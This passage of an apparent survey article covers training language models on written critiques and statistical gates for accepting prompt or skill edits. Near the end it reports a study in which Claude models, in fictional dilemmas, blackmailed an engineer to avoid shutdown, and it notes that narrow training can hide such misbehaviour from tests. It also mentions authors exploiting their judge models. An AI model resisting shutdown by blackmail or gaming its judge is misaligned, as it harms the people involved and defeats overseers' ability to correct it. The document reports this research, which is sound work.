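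In Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues replaced the human critics with the model itself. They collected 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. The model answered each prompt, then criticised and rewrote its answer four times, each time using one of 16 written principles chosen at random. The researchers then trained a fresh model on the rewrites, mixed with ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful. People found this model less harmful than the one that wrote the original answers, but more harmful than a model trained on human judgments of harm. A second stage, reinforcement learning from an AI judge's preferences, made it less harmful than the model trained on human judgments.

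Bai and colleagues also tried asking for a rewrite without a critique first. Small models did worse this way, but large models showed no noticeable difference. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its rewrites were generally less harmful than the originals. The researchers kept the critique step partly because it might show how the model had reasoned.

These methods train the model on good revisions and discard the rest. Other methods also show the model the critique during training, and the survey by Tayal and colleagues classes them as the least compressed kind. They suit a model that will always have a critic, but they don't directly teach it to write a first draft without one.

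### Practice with a critic

Training an author with a critic and rewarding both its attempts can leave its first attempts no better than training without a critic. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* tested this method with Llama 3.1 8B as the author and Qwen3 235B, a model with nearly thirty times as many parameters, as the critic. One task was Knights and Knaves, a logic puzzle about five people who each always lie or always tell the truth. After training with GRPO on both attempts, the author solved 35.2% of the puzzles at the first attempt and 63.6% at the second. An author trained on single attempts, with no critic, solved 37.3%.

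The author model had learned to answer well when given the task, its draft and a critique, but in ordinary use it has only the task. The pattern was the same for finding the shortest path through a grid, where the model scored 83.6% on its second attempt but 38.4% on its first. On a third puzzle, Binary Matrix, training with the critic did improve first attempts, which scored 95.0%, compared with 12.5% after training on single attempts.

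### Learning from the revised answer

The paper proposes two ways to improve the model's first attempt. One of them, Self Distillation, starts in the same way as Scheurer and colleagues' method. The model drafts an answer, reads a critique and writes a revision, and training then makes the model more likely to give that revision when it sees the original task. Unlike their method, Self Distillation also trains on revisions that fail.

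Let $P(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the author writes $y$ when it sees only $x$. For each revision $y_{1,i}$ in a group, training moves the weights in the direction

$$A_i \,\nabla \log P(y_{1,i} \mid x)$$

The gradient $\nabla \log P$ is the direction that makes the revision more likely, and the advantage $A_i$ sets how far to move. The critique doesn't appear in the formula, although the model had it in its context when it wrote the revision $y_{1,i}$.

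GRPO would compare each revision's reward with the average reward of the group's revisions. This goes wrong when the critic is good. Suppose rewards are 1 or 0 and each of $N$ revisions is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. All of them succeed with probability $p^N$ and all of them fail with probability $(1-p)^N$, so the chance that every reward is the same is

$$p^N + (1-p)^N$$

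In that case every advantage is zero. With the paper's group size of 8, this happens about 66% of the time when $p = 0.95$ and 92% of the time when $p = 0.99$. The author would therefore learn less from a better critic, even if nearly all of the author's first attempts were wrong.

The solution is to subtract the average reward of the *first* attempts:

$$A_i = r_{1,i} - \text{mean}(r_{0,1},\dots,r_{0,N})$$

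If two of eight first attempts are right and all eight revisions are, each revision now gets an advantage of 0.75 instead of zero. A wrong revision in that group would get −0.25. The average advantage across the group equals the improvement over the first attempts, so the author learns to imitate its revisions most strongly where the critique helped most. The signal disappears completely only when the author no longer needs the critique.

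The model wrote the revisions with a critique in view, so they aren't a fair sample of what it would write without one. The standard correction multiplies each advantage by the ratio between the revision's probabilities with and without the critique, but over a whole answer this ratio becomes extreme. On one set of competition problems, its natural logarithm averaged 142. The researchers dropped the correction and accepted some bias, which worked better than limiting the ratio to a narrow range. Their method also did better than copying only the correct revisions, which they attributed to its use of a baseline.

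### Learning to predict the critique

The other method, Feedback Modeling, adds a task to ordinary reinforcement learning. The author reads a problem and an attempted answer, and training makes it more likely to write what the critic wrote:

$$\text{loss} = -\log P(c \mid x, y)$$

It isn't obvious why learning to predict critiques should improve the author's answers, since the loss doesn't refer to a correct answer. The paper argues that rewards provide very little information when success is rare. If the author succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, as the untrained model did on Binary Matrix, it needs roughly 1,000 attempts to estimate even one direction of improvement. A critique of a failed attempt is dozens of words long, and predicting it requires the author to represent what went wrong. The mathematical argument for this covers only a simplified model early in training.

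An author model trained this way can also critique itself when no critic is available. Repeated self-critique improved its answers on logic puzzles and mathematics, although the gains levelled off after a few rounds.

The table gives first-attempt scores. "Prompt only" is Feedback Descent, which uses written feedback to improve the author's prompt without changing the weights.

| Test | Untrained | Prompt only | Reward, one attempt | Reward, two attempts | Copying revisions | Predicting critiques |
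|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 5.5% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 0.5% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 3.5% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 | 37.6% | 42.4% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5% | 5.4% | 4.2% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| LitBench stories (1–10) | 4.20 | 8.25 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
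| WritingBench (1–10) | 5.71 | 5.30 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

The gains over reward alone are very large on two of the puzzles and modest on mathematics. On AIME, which has 30 problems, a gain of 1.6 points is about half a problem. The paper attributes the difference to how closely the training tasks resembled the test. The same program generated the 19,800 training puzzles and the 200 test puzzles, while the mathematics tests came from different sources than the training problems.

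### What the critic gave away

To test whether the content of the critiques mattered, the researchers replaced each critique with the sentence "Your previous answer was correct" or "Your previous answer was incorrect". Self Distillation then did considerably worse on both MATH500 and Knights and Knaves. The content clearly helped, although some of it was the answer itself.

In one published example, the author claims there is no way through a grid, and the critic lists the correct route cell by cell. In another, the critic corrects an addition and gives the right total. An author that learns from such revisions is partly copying a much stronger model's solutions. The researchers didn't train an author directly on the critic's solutions for comparison, so the experiment can't show how much the criticism adds beyond a strong model's answers.

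Still, in the grid example, critique taught the author something that reward alone did not. Under ordinary GRPO, the author got stuck answering "infeasible" to every grid. That answer earns some reward because it is right whenever no route exists, and an author that never tries a route never receives the higher reward that one would earn. A critique that points to an open cell stops the author from always answering "infeasible".

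In a less encouraging example, the critic suggests trying a truth table on a Knights and Knaves puzzle. The revision mentions truth tables, contradictions and logical implications over fourteen steps, but works none of them out before giving the correct answer. The reward depends only on that answer, so training would also make the fourteen empty steps more likely.

### Rereading the attempt

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) introduces SDPO, a form of on-policy distillation in which the model is its own teacher, as in Cursor's training of Composer. The model writes an answer and gets feedback, such as an error message. Instead of writing a revision, it then recomputes the probability of each token in its answer with the feedback in context. Training moves the model's original probabilities towards the new ones.

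For a task $x$, answer $y$ and feedback $f$, the loss is

$$\text{loss} = \sum_t \text{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\|\; P_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big)$$

This has the same form as the loss for on-policy critique distillation, in which Jin, Li and colleagues used a weaker model's critiques. In SDPO, the teacher is a copy of the author that changes slowly as the author learns. A frozen copy worked almost as well, but training eventually collapsed when the teacher changed as fast as the author.

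In effect, each token gets its own advantage:

$$A_t = \log\frac{P_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

In the paper's example, someone asks for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and the model answers with `range(1, n + 1)`, which includes n because Python ranges exclude their end value. The feedback is "Don't include n." When the model rereads its answer with this feedback, it assigns a lower probability to the part that extends the range to n, while the probabilities of most other tokens barely change. If a token's probability fell from 0.9 to 0.1, for instance, its advantage would be about −2.2.

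The example also shows that training on feedback can make the author apply one user's preference to everyone. "All numbers from 1 to n" normally includes n, so the first answer was reasonable and the feedback reflected what one user wanted. After training, the author would be more likely to leave n out whenever anyone made the same request, with no feedback in its context to explain why. A preference like that belongs in stored instructions, where it can apply to one user or project.

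### Results on programming problems

Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming-contest problems. The model solved 27.9% of them before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. The model solved 42.7% after being trained to copy its own successful revisions, a method similar to that of Scheurer and colleagues.

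Training and testing appear to use the same 131 problems. During training, the model gets feedback from a random half of each problem's tests, and its final score depends on the full set. The result therefore shows that the model learns to solve particular problems faster with SDPO, but it isn't evidence that the model will write better programs for new ones. In science and tool use, where the feedback for a failed attempt was one of the model's own successful attempts, the researchers did hold out separate questions for testing. SDPO averaged 70.2% on these and GRPO 66.6%, though GRPO did better in biology.

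On programming problems, SDPO scored highest when its feedback included both the test output and a successful attempt to compare against. It reached 48.3% with both, 42.6% with only the successful attempt, and 39.9% with only the test output. The last figure is slightly below GRPO's final score, though SDPO reached it earlier in training. The two kinds of feedback complement each other because an error message describes the failure and a working program shows what to write instead, like the evidence and the proposed change in a critique.

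SDPO depends on the model's ability to interpret feedback. Its lead over GRPO grew with model size, and it did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small older model. Mixing in some of GRPO's reward helped a weak model but slightly hurt an 8-billion-parameter one. Hübotter and colleagues also warn that uninformative or misleading feedback may leave the model unable to learn. SDPO has no filter like the one Jin, Li and colleagues use, which discards a critique unless the revised answer is correct. If an outdated test rejected a correct program, the model would reassess its code using the false feedback and learn to avoid writing that code.

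### Does the feedback do the teaching?

Later studies of self-distillation are more sceptical. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) tested SDPO and OPSD, a related method in which the teacher sees a correct solution instead of feedback. The tests covered programming, science, tool use and mathematics, with models of up to 14 billion parameters. The gains didn't consistently carry over to unseen problems, and the paper attributes most of them to overfitting or to the transfer of reasoning habits the model already had. Self-distillation also moved the weights in a direction that had little in common with the one that would have raised the reward.

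A teacher can improve a student without using the extra information. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026) compared teachers that saw a worked solution with teachers that saw only the problem. Teachers with only the problem often did as well or better. The largest gains came when the teacher used thinking mode, in which a model writes out long reasoning before it answers, and the student was trained and tested without that mode. The student was learning some of what the model could already do by thinking for longer.

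Qiu and Agarwal tested only mathematics, with a worked solution as the hidden information, so their result doesn't rule out a benefit from critiques. But the two studies show that a better first draft after training doesn't prove that the author learned from the feedback. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) includes a useful control, in which the teacher receives the solution to an unrelated problem. An equivalent control for critiques would train one author on critiques of its own drafts and another on critiques of different drafts, as Kim, Khalifa and colleagues did when they measured the effect of critiques on revisions.

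The form of the hidden information also matters. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of these methods, reports that full solutions harm models that rely on long reasoning, while test results and critiques focused on the error have helped. The critiques came from a study by Kara and Ersoy, whose critic copies the correct steps of the student's reasoning word for word and rewrites only the wrong ones, in the student's style. This concentrates the training signal on the tokens where the reasoning fails. A full solution may take a different approach from the first line, so the teacher would penalize much of the answer for reasons unrelated to any mistake. The student can also learn shortcuts that make sense only with the solution in view.

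A written critique has another advantage over a bare solution because the critic can reason about mistakes first and put the result in the feedback. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) cites earlier evidence that finding a mistake in reasoning can itself require explicit reasoning. A teacher that only assigns probabilities to existing tokens writes no reasoning of its own.

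Training on such detailed signals may also discourage useful hesitation. Hübotter and colleagues welcomed SDPO's shorter answers, which were less than a third as long as GRPO's and had fewer uses of "Wait" and "Hmm" and less repetitive reasoning. However, *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) finds that token-level feedback can make models with long reasoning budgets worse at searching for answers. The student has to consider alternatives when it faces a new problem, but it learns from a teacher that doesn't need to because it already has the outcome.

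### Training the judge with the comments

Stories and research plans have no tests or answer keys, and expert criticism of them is expensive. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, use the expert's comments to train a judge, which then scores as many new drafts as the author can write. One author, Qwen3-8B, wrote 1,000-word stories. The other, Claude Haiku 4.5, planned the first experiment for proposed research projects in AI alignment. Stronger Claude models took the place of human experts. The best version of the method works like this:

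1. The author writes a set of drafts, and the expert discusses and scores each one.
2. A judge, which starts as a copy of the author's model, learns to reproduce the expert's assessments.
3. The author trains with GRPO to raise the judge's scores.
4. After a few hundred steps, before the author has learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses too far, the expert assesses fresh drafts. The judge learns from these assessments, and the author continues training.

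To set a ceiling for comparison, Ye and Benton trained each author directly on roughly 100,000 of the expert's own scores. This raised story scores by 39 points out of 100 and plan scores by 18. The table shows how much of that improvement each cheaper method achieved.

| Method | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with no expert feedback | 8% | 39% |
| Judge with a rubric based on expert feedback | 35% | About 35% |
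| Judge trained on expert feedback | 80–100% | 100% |
| Rewritten prompt for the author, same weights | 0% | 25% |

On stories, training the judge recovered about 80% of the improvement with up to 20 times fewer expert assessments than the ceiling required, and all of it with 3 times fewer. On research plans, it recovered all of the improvement with 10 times fewer. Giving the judge a rubric took less expert time but helped only on stories, perhaps because Haiku 4.5 was already a reasonable judge without one.

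The expert's comments mattered more than its scores. When the judge learned only to predict scores, the author began to exploit it within 200 steps every time, even though the judge had as many training examples as in the largest run with comments. A judge trained on comments alone did as well as one trained on both. A score of 60 could be due to a dull ending or clumsy dialogue, and a judge that has to guess the reason may choose something irrelevant that happened to coincide with low scores.

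These results measure how well the author model learned to write drafts that one particular expert model scores highly, since that expert both gave the feedback and scored the final drafts. Nobody carried out the research plans. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice. Training on the expert's own scores for too long made the author model's drafts repetitive.

### Weights or stored instructions?

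Experiments seem to disagree about whether lessons from feedback work better in a model's weights or in its prompt. Agrawal and colleagues' GEPA, which rewrites prompts, beat GRPO, which trains the weights, on average and with far fewer attempts. But in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, a model with a rewritten prompt scored only 5.5% on Knights and Knaves, while training on critiques raised its score above 80%. Ye and Benton also found prompts much weaker than training.

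Part of the conflict comes from what each study compared. GRPO uses only scores to update the model's weights, while GEPA uses written feedback to revise the prompt. The GEPA comparison therefore changed both the kind of feedback and where the lesson was stored. It is quite possible that putting lessons from written feedback in the prompt works better than training the weights on scores, and that training the weights on written feedback works better than either. The table of first-attempt scores fits this ordering on LitBench, where training on revisions scored 8.80, the prompt-only method 8.25 and reward alone 6.83.

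Whether a lesson needs training also depends on what kind of lesson it is. GEPA's advice to search for what the first results left out fits in a sentence, and an author that reads it can act on it immediately. A prompt can also tell an author what sort of story a judge likes. But Llama 3.1 8B could already name a truth table and still not complete one, so it needed practice, and telling it to use truth tables wouldn't have helped much. The need for practice may also explain why GRPO did better than GEPA on AIME problems. As models become more capable, a prompt should be enough for more lessons.

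Feedback Descent had five rounds and 200 training puzzles, while the training methods had 19,800 puzzles. The researchers report that more examples didn't noticeably help Feedback Descent, but they had to write their own version of it because there was no public code. With a few hundred examples, a prompt is usually the better choice, but weights can keep absorbing detail well after a file of instructions has become too long to be useful.

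Hübotter and colleagues tested this limit on nine programming problems that Qwen3-8B almost never solved. One version of the model kept the feedback from its earlier attempts in the prompt, and another used SDPO to train on each piece of feedback as it arrived. After 2,750 attempts, the chance of having found a solution was 35.6% with the feedback in the prompt, 41.5% with retrying and no feedback, and 53.2% with training. The prompt filled up after about 1,000 attempts, and the model then had to drop the oldest feedback. A well-edited file of lessons might have done better than this raw record, but nobody tested one.

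Training on a narrow task can also make a model worse at unrelated tasks. After SDPO training on programming problems, Qwen3-8B's average on four other measures fell from 43.5 to 42.4, and its creative writing score fell from 13.7 to 11.1. With GRPO, the average fell slightly further, to 41.8. Prompts may have the same problem outside their subject. On WritingBench, the prompt-only method scored 5.30, below the untrained model's 5.71, possibly because it had learned its advice from stories and the test also covers law and finance. But a developer can quickly remove a prompt for such tasks.

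It makes sense to put a new lesson in stored instructions first. The lesson becomes a candidate for training if it keeps proving right across many tasks and users, or if the author understands the instruction but can't carry it out. The critiques and revisions collected in the meantime can serve as training data.

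## How can an update be checked before it is kept?

A *gate* is the rule that decides whether to keep a proposed update. The usual gate scores the author on a set of validation tasks before and after the update, and keeps the update if the average score rises. SkillOpt uses this kind of gate, and GEPA first applies a similar rule to a few tasks at a time.

Suppose an author solves 24 of 40 validation tasks. After a new line goes into its stored instructions, it solves 26, so the gate keeps the line. But the author may have solved five new tasks and failed three that it used to solve. The average doesn't show these three *regressions*, and anyone who relied on the author for those tasks is now worse off.

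The rise may also be luck, because a model can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next with the same instructions. If the author has a 60% chance of solving each of the 40 tasks, its score has a standard deviation of about 8 points. An edit that does nothing will then beat a fresh run of the old version about 45% of the time. If a system tries ten such edits, the best of them will score about 72% on average, although the author is no better than before. The highest of several noisy scores is usually too high, an effect called the *optimizer's curse*.

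### How often the usual rule goes wrong

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) counted the useless edits that are accepted. Small Qwen models, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, answered school mathematics questions while another model kept proposing changes to their prompt. Although no large improvement was possible, the usual rule, applied with 40 validation questions, accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, depending on the model. On a separate set of 120 questions, 72% to 100% of the accepted changes brought no improvement. The smallest model ended up 4.9 points worse than it started, while the largest did not get worse.

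Agents that improve overall also lose some abilities. *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 16 agents built on GPT-5.4, after one of four methods, including GEPA, had changed their prompts, tools or surrounding code. Each agent attempted every task eight times before the changes and eight times after. All 16 gained some tasks and lost others, where a lost task is one that the agent solved at least once before the changes and never afterwards. One agent's average success rate on 97 banking tasks rose from 27.4% to 32.6%, but it lost 10 tasks while gaining 13.

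Some of these losses are due to chance. An agent that solves a task one time in eight will fail it eight times in a row about 34% of the time. Comparing two sets of eight runs by the unchanged agent would show how many losses to expect without any edit.

### Counting wins and regressions separately

SAGE, a gate from Wang, Xia and colleagues, compares the old and new versions on each validation task. Let $w$ be the number of tasks that only the new version solves (wins) and $\ell$ the number that only the old version solves (regressions). Tasks with the same result under both versions drop out. The weighted gain is

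$$\Delta = w - \lambda\ell$$

where $\lambda$, which is at least 1, sets how many wins it takes to make up for one regression. The gate keeps an edit only if it meets three conditions:

1. The weighted gain is above zero.
2. A statistical test gives a $p$-value below a chosen threshold, such as 0.05.
3. The edit breaks no more than a set share of the tasks that the old version solved.

The test uses only the tasks whose result changed:

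$$p = \Pr\big[\text{Bin}(w+\ell,\; q) \ge w\big], \qquad q = \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

Here $\text{Bin}(m, q)$ is the number of successes in $m$ independent tries, each succeeding with probability $q$. An edit breaks even when its share of wins is $q$, which is one half when $\lambda$ is 1 and two thirds when $\lambda$ is 2. So $p$ is the probability that an edit that only breaks even would produce a result at least as good as the observed one.

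| $\lambda$ | Wins | Regressions | Weighted gain | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0.039 |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 6 | 0.14 |

The first row shows the edit from the opening example, with five wins and three regressions. The usual rule keeps it, but a useless edit would do at least this well 36% of the time. The last two rows show the effect of one regression when $\lambda$ is 2. At a threshold of 0.05, eight wins are enough with no regressions, but an edit with one regression needs twelve.

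The paper's formula has "greater than" where the one above has "at least", which must be a misprint. The printed version leaves out the observed result, so eight wins and no regressions would give a $p$-value of exactly zero. It also contradicts the paper's statement that $p$ equals 1 when no task has changed.

To test the gate, Wang, Xia and colleagues kept SkillOpt's method of proposing edits and changed only the rule for accepting them. Both versions had the same number of proposals and token budget. When DeepSeek-V4 was the author on LiveMath, a set of advanced mathematics questions, edits accepted under the usual rule broke 36.5% of the tasks it could already solve. Under SAGE the figure was 0%, and the final score rose from 34.15 to 48.78. Across four models and five benchmarks, SAGE lowered the regression rate in 19 of 20 combinations and tied in the other. Its final score was higher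 in all 20, by 8.7 points on average. Comparing the versions task by task accounted for 6.2 of those points, and adding the statistical test for the other 2.5.

Rejecting more edits leads to a better author because each new edit builds on the last accepted one. A harmful edit, if accepted, affects the rest of the search.

SAGE's low regression rate is partly a result of its design, because it rejects edits that cause regressions. The final scores are better evidence, although the paper gives no error bars for them. SAGE also has three settings that the researchers tuned on held-out data, while the usual rule has none. The gate only works on tasks with a clear pass or fail, so a story that improves from 6 to 7 out of 10 would need a different test.

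### Stopping a test early

Running every validation task for every edit takes a lot of compute. Stopping as soon as an edit looks good would reduce this, but with an ordinary significance test it makes false positives more likely, because each check of the $p$-value is another chance for it to fall below 0.05 by luck.

ZayxShawn's gate, PACE, avoids the problem by treating the test as a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 after each win and by 0.5 after each regression, and accepts the edit if the stake reaches 20. If the edit is useless, wins and regressions are equally likely, so each bet is fair, and a theorem about fair bets limits the chance of *ever* reaching 20 to 1 in 20. Eight wins in a row bring the stake to 25.6, while five wins and three regressions leave it at 0.95.

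In one experiment, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction in the prompt, and one proposed edit brought a large real gain by deleting it. PACE accepted only that edit in all five runs with each of two models. The usual rule accepted about three edits per run, of which 30% to 42% brought no improvement. PACE also used about 18% fewer evaluations.

SAGE and PACE limit the risk of accepting a useless edit for each edit, not for a whole run. If a system proposes 100 useless edits and each has up to a 5% chance of passing, about five may get through. Reusing the same validation tasks adds to the problem, because later edits respond to earlier results on those tasks. A developer still needs a final set of tasks that played no part in any decision.

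### The price of a strict gate

A strict gate rejects some good edits. When ZayxShawn planted a milder instruction, PACE gained 14 points and the usual rule gained 18, although 17% of the changes the usual rule accepted were useless.

Small validation sets make this worse. Suppose an edit fixes 10% of tasks and breaks 2%, which most developers would welcome. On 40 tasks, it would typically produce about four wins and one regression. Even with $\lambda$ at 1, SAGE's test then gives a $p$-value of 0.19, and the gate rejects the edit. On 100 tasks, ten wins and two regressions give 0.019, and the gate accepts it. A developer with only 40 tasks can run each one several times, which reduces the random variation between runs but doesn't make the tasks more varied.

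Wang, Wang and colleagues replayed past decisions under a stricter rule to measure what would be lost. The rule required an edited agent to have a higher average score and an average loss across tasks of no more than 0.05. The version that later proved best survived in 15 of 16 pools of candidates under the original gates, but in only 6 under the stricter rule.

They also reduced regressions without a stricter gate. Their own method, AGE, requires the model that writes the edits to name the behaviour each edit is meant to change, inspect everything that depends on that behaviour, and preserve what already works. Its gate still accepts any edit that raises the validation score, and breaks ties by cost. AGE had the highest average success rate in all four settings. Compared with the method it was built on, it lost fewer tasks in three settings and the same number in the fourth. Each setting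 was run only once, so the ranking could change, but the results suggest that a developer should improve how a system writes edits as well as how it tests them.

One compromise is to keep rejected edits on file. An edit with four wins and one regression isn't proven, but it may be worth testing again when more tasks are available.

### Retesting old failures and old successes

A random sample of tasks is an inefficient way to look for regressions in a weak author, because few of the tasks are ones it can already do. Moll, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *GRASP*, test each edit on a balanced set instead. Their agents worked with simulated medical records, for example looking up test results and ordering medication. The process is as follows:

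1. After a batch of 48 tasks, a model groups the failures by cause and proposes up to four edits. Each edit adds, changes or removes one skill in a small library.
2. The system picks up to 36 tasks from earlier batches, half of which the agent failed and half of which it solved.
3. The agent repeats these tasks with the current library, then with each edited version.
4. The system applies the best edit that passes the gate, or none.

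Let $F_0$ be the number of earlier failures that the agent now solves with the current library, and $R_0$ the number of earlier successes that it now fails. Let $F$ and $R$ be the same counts with the edit. The gate requires

$$(F - F_0) - (R - R_0) > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad R \le R_0$$

Suppose $F_0$ is 3 and $R_0$ is 1. An edit with $F = 8$ and $R = 1$ passes the gate. An edit with $F = 12$ and $R = 2$ has a larger net gain, but the gate rejects it because one more old success fails than with the current library. Repeating the tasks with the current library matters because some earlier failures were bad luck, and the agent would solve those tasks on a second attempt without the edit.

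On the MedAgentBench benchmark, GRASP raised the success rate of gpt-oss-120b from 40.6% to 88.8%, while the best of five rival methods reached 67.8%. When the researchers removed the gate and applied every proposed edit, the success rate fell to 63.5%, and with only one proposal per batch it fell to 40.1%, no better than with no skills. When they ran all the tests but ignored the results in choosing an edit, the rate was 67.2% to 70.8%, so the extra computation doesn't explain the gain.

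Even with a gate, a method's gains may not carry over to new kinds of task. Moll and colleagues added the same gate to the five rivals. With one proposal at a time, each improved by 1.6 to 15.0 points on the kinds of task it had trained on, but the average change on new kinds was about zero. The researchers attribute GRASP's better generalization to its small library, in which the system can change and delete skills as well as add them. GRASP made little difference on open-ended operating-system tasks (48.6% to 49.5%), where failures are less likely to recur in the same form.

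GRASP's rule is strict about regressions, but an edit can still pass by luck. Suppose that on any new attempt the agent solves 20% of the tasks it failed before and fails 5% of the ones it solved. An edit that does nothing would then pass about a third of the time on 36 tasks, and the system tries up to four edits per batch. The rule also compares totals, so $R$ would not change if an edit broke one old success while another recovered. To limit the damage, GRASP scores the library on separate validation tasks after each pass through the training data and keeps the best version. SAGE's test could be added to GRASP's balanced set, but with 36 tasks it would reject many good edits.

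### Having a model read the edit

A check that needs much less computation has a model read the edit without running any tasks. *A Wrong Turn Does Not Ruin the Journey* (Feng, Wang and Sun, 2026) introduces SkillPivot, a system that shows a reviewing model the old and new text of a skill. The model gives two scores from 0 to 1, one for preserving the useful rules in the old text and one for adding a rule that applies beyond the failures that prompted it. The system keeps the edit if both scores are at least 0.5.

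This kind of review can catch an edit that deletes a safety warning or names one particular customer, even if no validation task covers it. But a reviewing model, like a human reader, can't always predict how a rule will affect the author. In SkillPivot, the same model writes and reviews each edit, so a misunderstanding behind the edit may also affect the review.

The evidence for the review step is weak. SkillPivot as a whole raised average accuracy on ToolQA, a test of answering questions with tools, from 53.2% to 59.4%. But when Feng and colleagues removed the review, accuracy was slightly higher on some groups of tasks. They argue that the review prevents bad rules from building up over many rounds, which is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show it. Reading an update works best as a first filter, before the author spends time on test runs.

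### Fixed references and edits that change nothing

An update can also change the critic, and then the check needs a source of correct answers other than the critic. *AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions from people who use the supercomputers at Argonne National Laboratory. A second part of the system uses the logs to diagnose why an answer failed, for example because the documentation lacked the information or the search missed it. The researchers wanted to improve the rules and prompts behind these diagnoses.

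In one study, researchers first had scientists label 150 cases, then froze the labels so that no later change could affect them. They kept 52 cases for evaluation and used the other 98 to develop changes. For each proposed change, they named in advance the cases that should improve and the control cases that should stay the same. They accepted 3 of the 12 proposed changes. Agreement with the scientists' labels rose from 108 to 123 of the 150 cases, and from 35 to 40 of the 52 evaluation cases.

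Naming the target cases in advance prevents a developer from trying an edit and then choosing whichever cases happened to improve as the target. But about two thirds of the cases had a reference label from only one expert, and a gain of five on 52 cases could still be partly luck.

Jiang and colleagues also tested *null edits*, which change the wording of a prompt but not its meaning. In two runs with such an edit, 9 and 11 of the 171 diagnoses changed. Only two cases changed both times, so the researchers couldn't prevent these changes by removing a few unstable cases. If an edit changes about ten diagnoses, that is therefore not evidence that the change in meaning had any effect.

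Another of their experiments shows how much an unchanged system can seem to improve. They wanted the assistant to ask fewer unnecessary questions. Claude Opus 4.8, answering 288 user questions, asked for clarification 145 times in the first run, 128 times in a second run with the same prompt, and 101 times with the new prompt. The total fell by 44 from the first run to the new prompt, but only 27 of that can be credited to the edit, because it had already fallen by 17 with the prompt unchanged. Developers often choose a problem to fix because a recent result looked bad, and an unusually bad result tends to be followed by a more ordinary one.

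The researchers also counted the opposite mistake, in which the assistant answered without asking for information it needed. These cases rose from 4 to 9 with Claude and from 17 to 24 with GPT-5.6. The new prompt still did more good than harm, but a test that counted only unnecessary questions would not have shown this increase. Jiang and colleagues left the decision to experts and had not deployed the new prompt.

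### When new tasks arrive

An update that passes a test on current tasks can still fail on later ones. In July 2026, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi tested this in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* with hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has agents solve problems by typing commands. Three methods each improved the same GPT-5.5 agent on 12 tasks. The researchers then added 10 new tasks and tested the agents again before letting each method continue on all 22.

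| Agent | 12 tasks, after phase one | All 22 tasks, before phase two | All 22 tasks, after phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 62.5% | 56.8% | 56.8% |
| GEPA | 70.8% | 54.5% | 72.7% |
| Meta Harness | 66.6% | 68.2% | 59.1% |
| RELAI-VCL | 79.2% | 72.7% | 77.3% |

GEPA's prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 in the first phase and 195 in the second. Much of the added text was lessons about particular tasks, which explains why it helped on the original 12 tasks but not on the new ones. Once the new tasks were included, the agent fell below the unchanged baseline. It recovered when GEPA could train on them, but it might fall again with the next set of new tasks.

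RELAI-VCL rejects any edit that breaks tasks the agent could already do, and it came first at every stage. The three researchers work for RELAI, the company that sells it. They argue that this rule also favours general improvements, because a narrow trick for one task is more likely to break another. This is plausible, but RELAI-VCL could also change the agent's tools and code, while GEPA could change only the prompt. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the rule from that of being able to make these extra changes.

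The samples are also very small. Each agent attempted each of the 22 tasks twice, and GEPA's agent succeeded in 24 of its 44 attempts, one fewer than the unchanged agent. On the 10 new tasks alone, the scores imply 7 successes in 20 attempts for GEPA, 10 for the unchanged agent and 13 for RELAI-VCL. The growth of GEPA's prompt is stronger evidence of overfitting than its score.

Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi report that every new version Meta Harness produced in the second phase was worse than the agent it already had, yet the final agent was one of the new versions. Any gate should prevent this, and keeping the old agent would have preserved its score of 68.2%.

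### Good results on familiar cases can mislead

The same problem is more serious in training, because training can change behaviour that no test covers. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which Anthropic's Claude models sometimes behaved badly, for example by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests.

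The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI acted well. Misbehaviour fell only to 15%. When the training examples also explained the ethical reasons for acting well, it fell to about 3%, and with roughly three times as much data, to about 1%. A gate based only on these tests would have accepted the update. The model had learned to behave well in dilemmas like those it was trained on, but a separate automated audit, which covers a wider range of situations, did not show a matching improvement.

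Such an update can be worse than a useless one. The tests had been a warning sign of a broader problem, and the training removed that sign. Kutasov and colleagues therefore consider this kind of training risky, but they think it is sensible for narrow problems, such as one specific way of getting around a model's safeguards.

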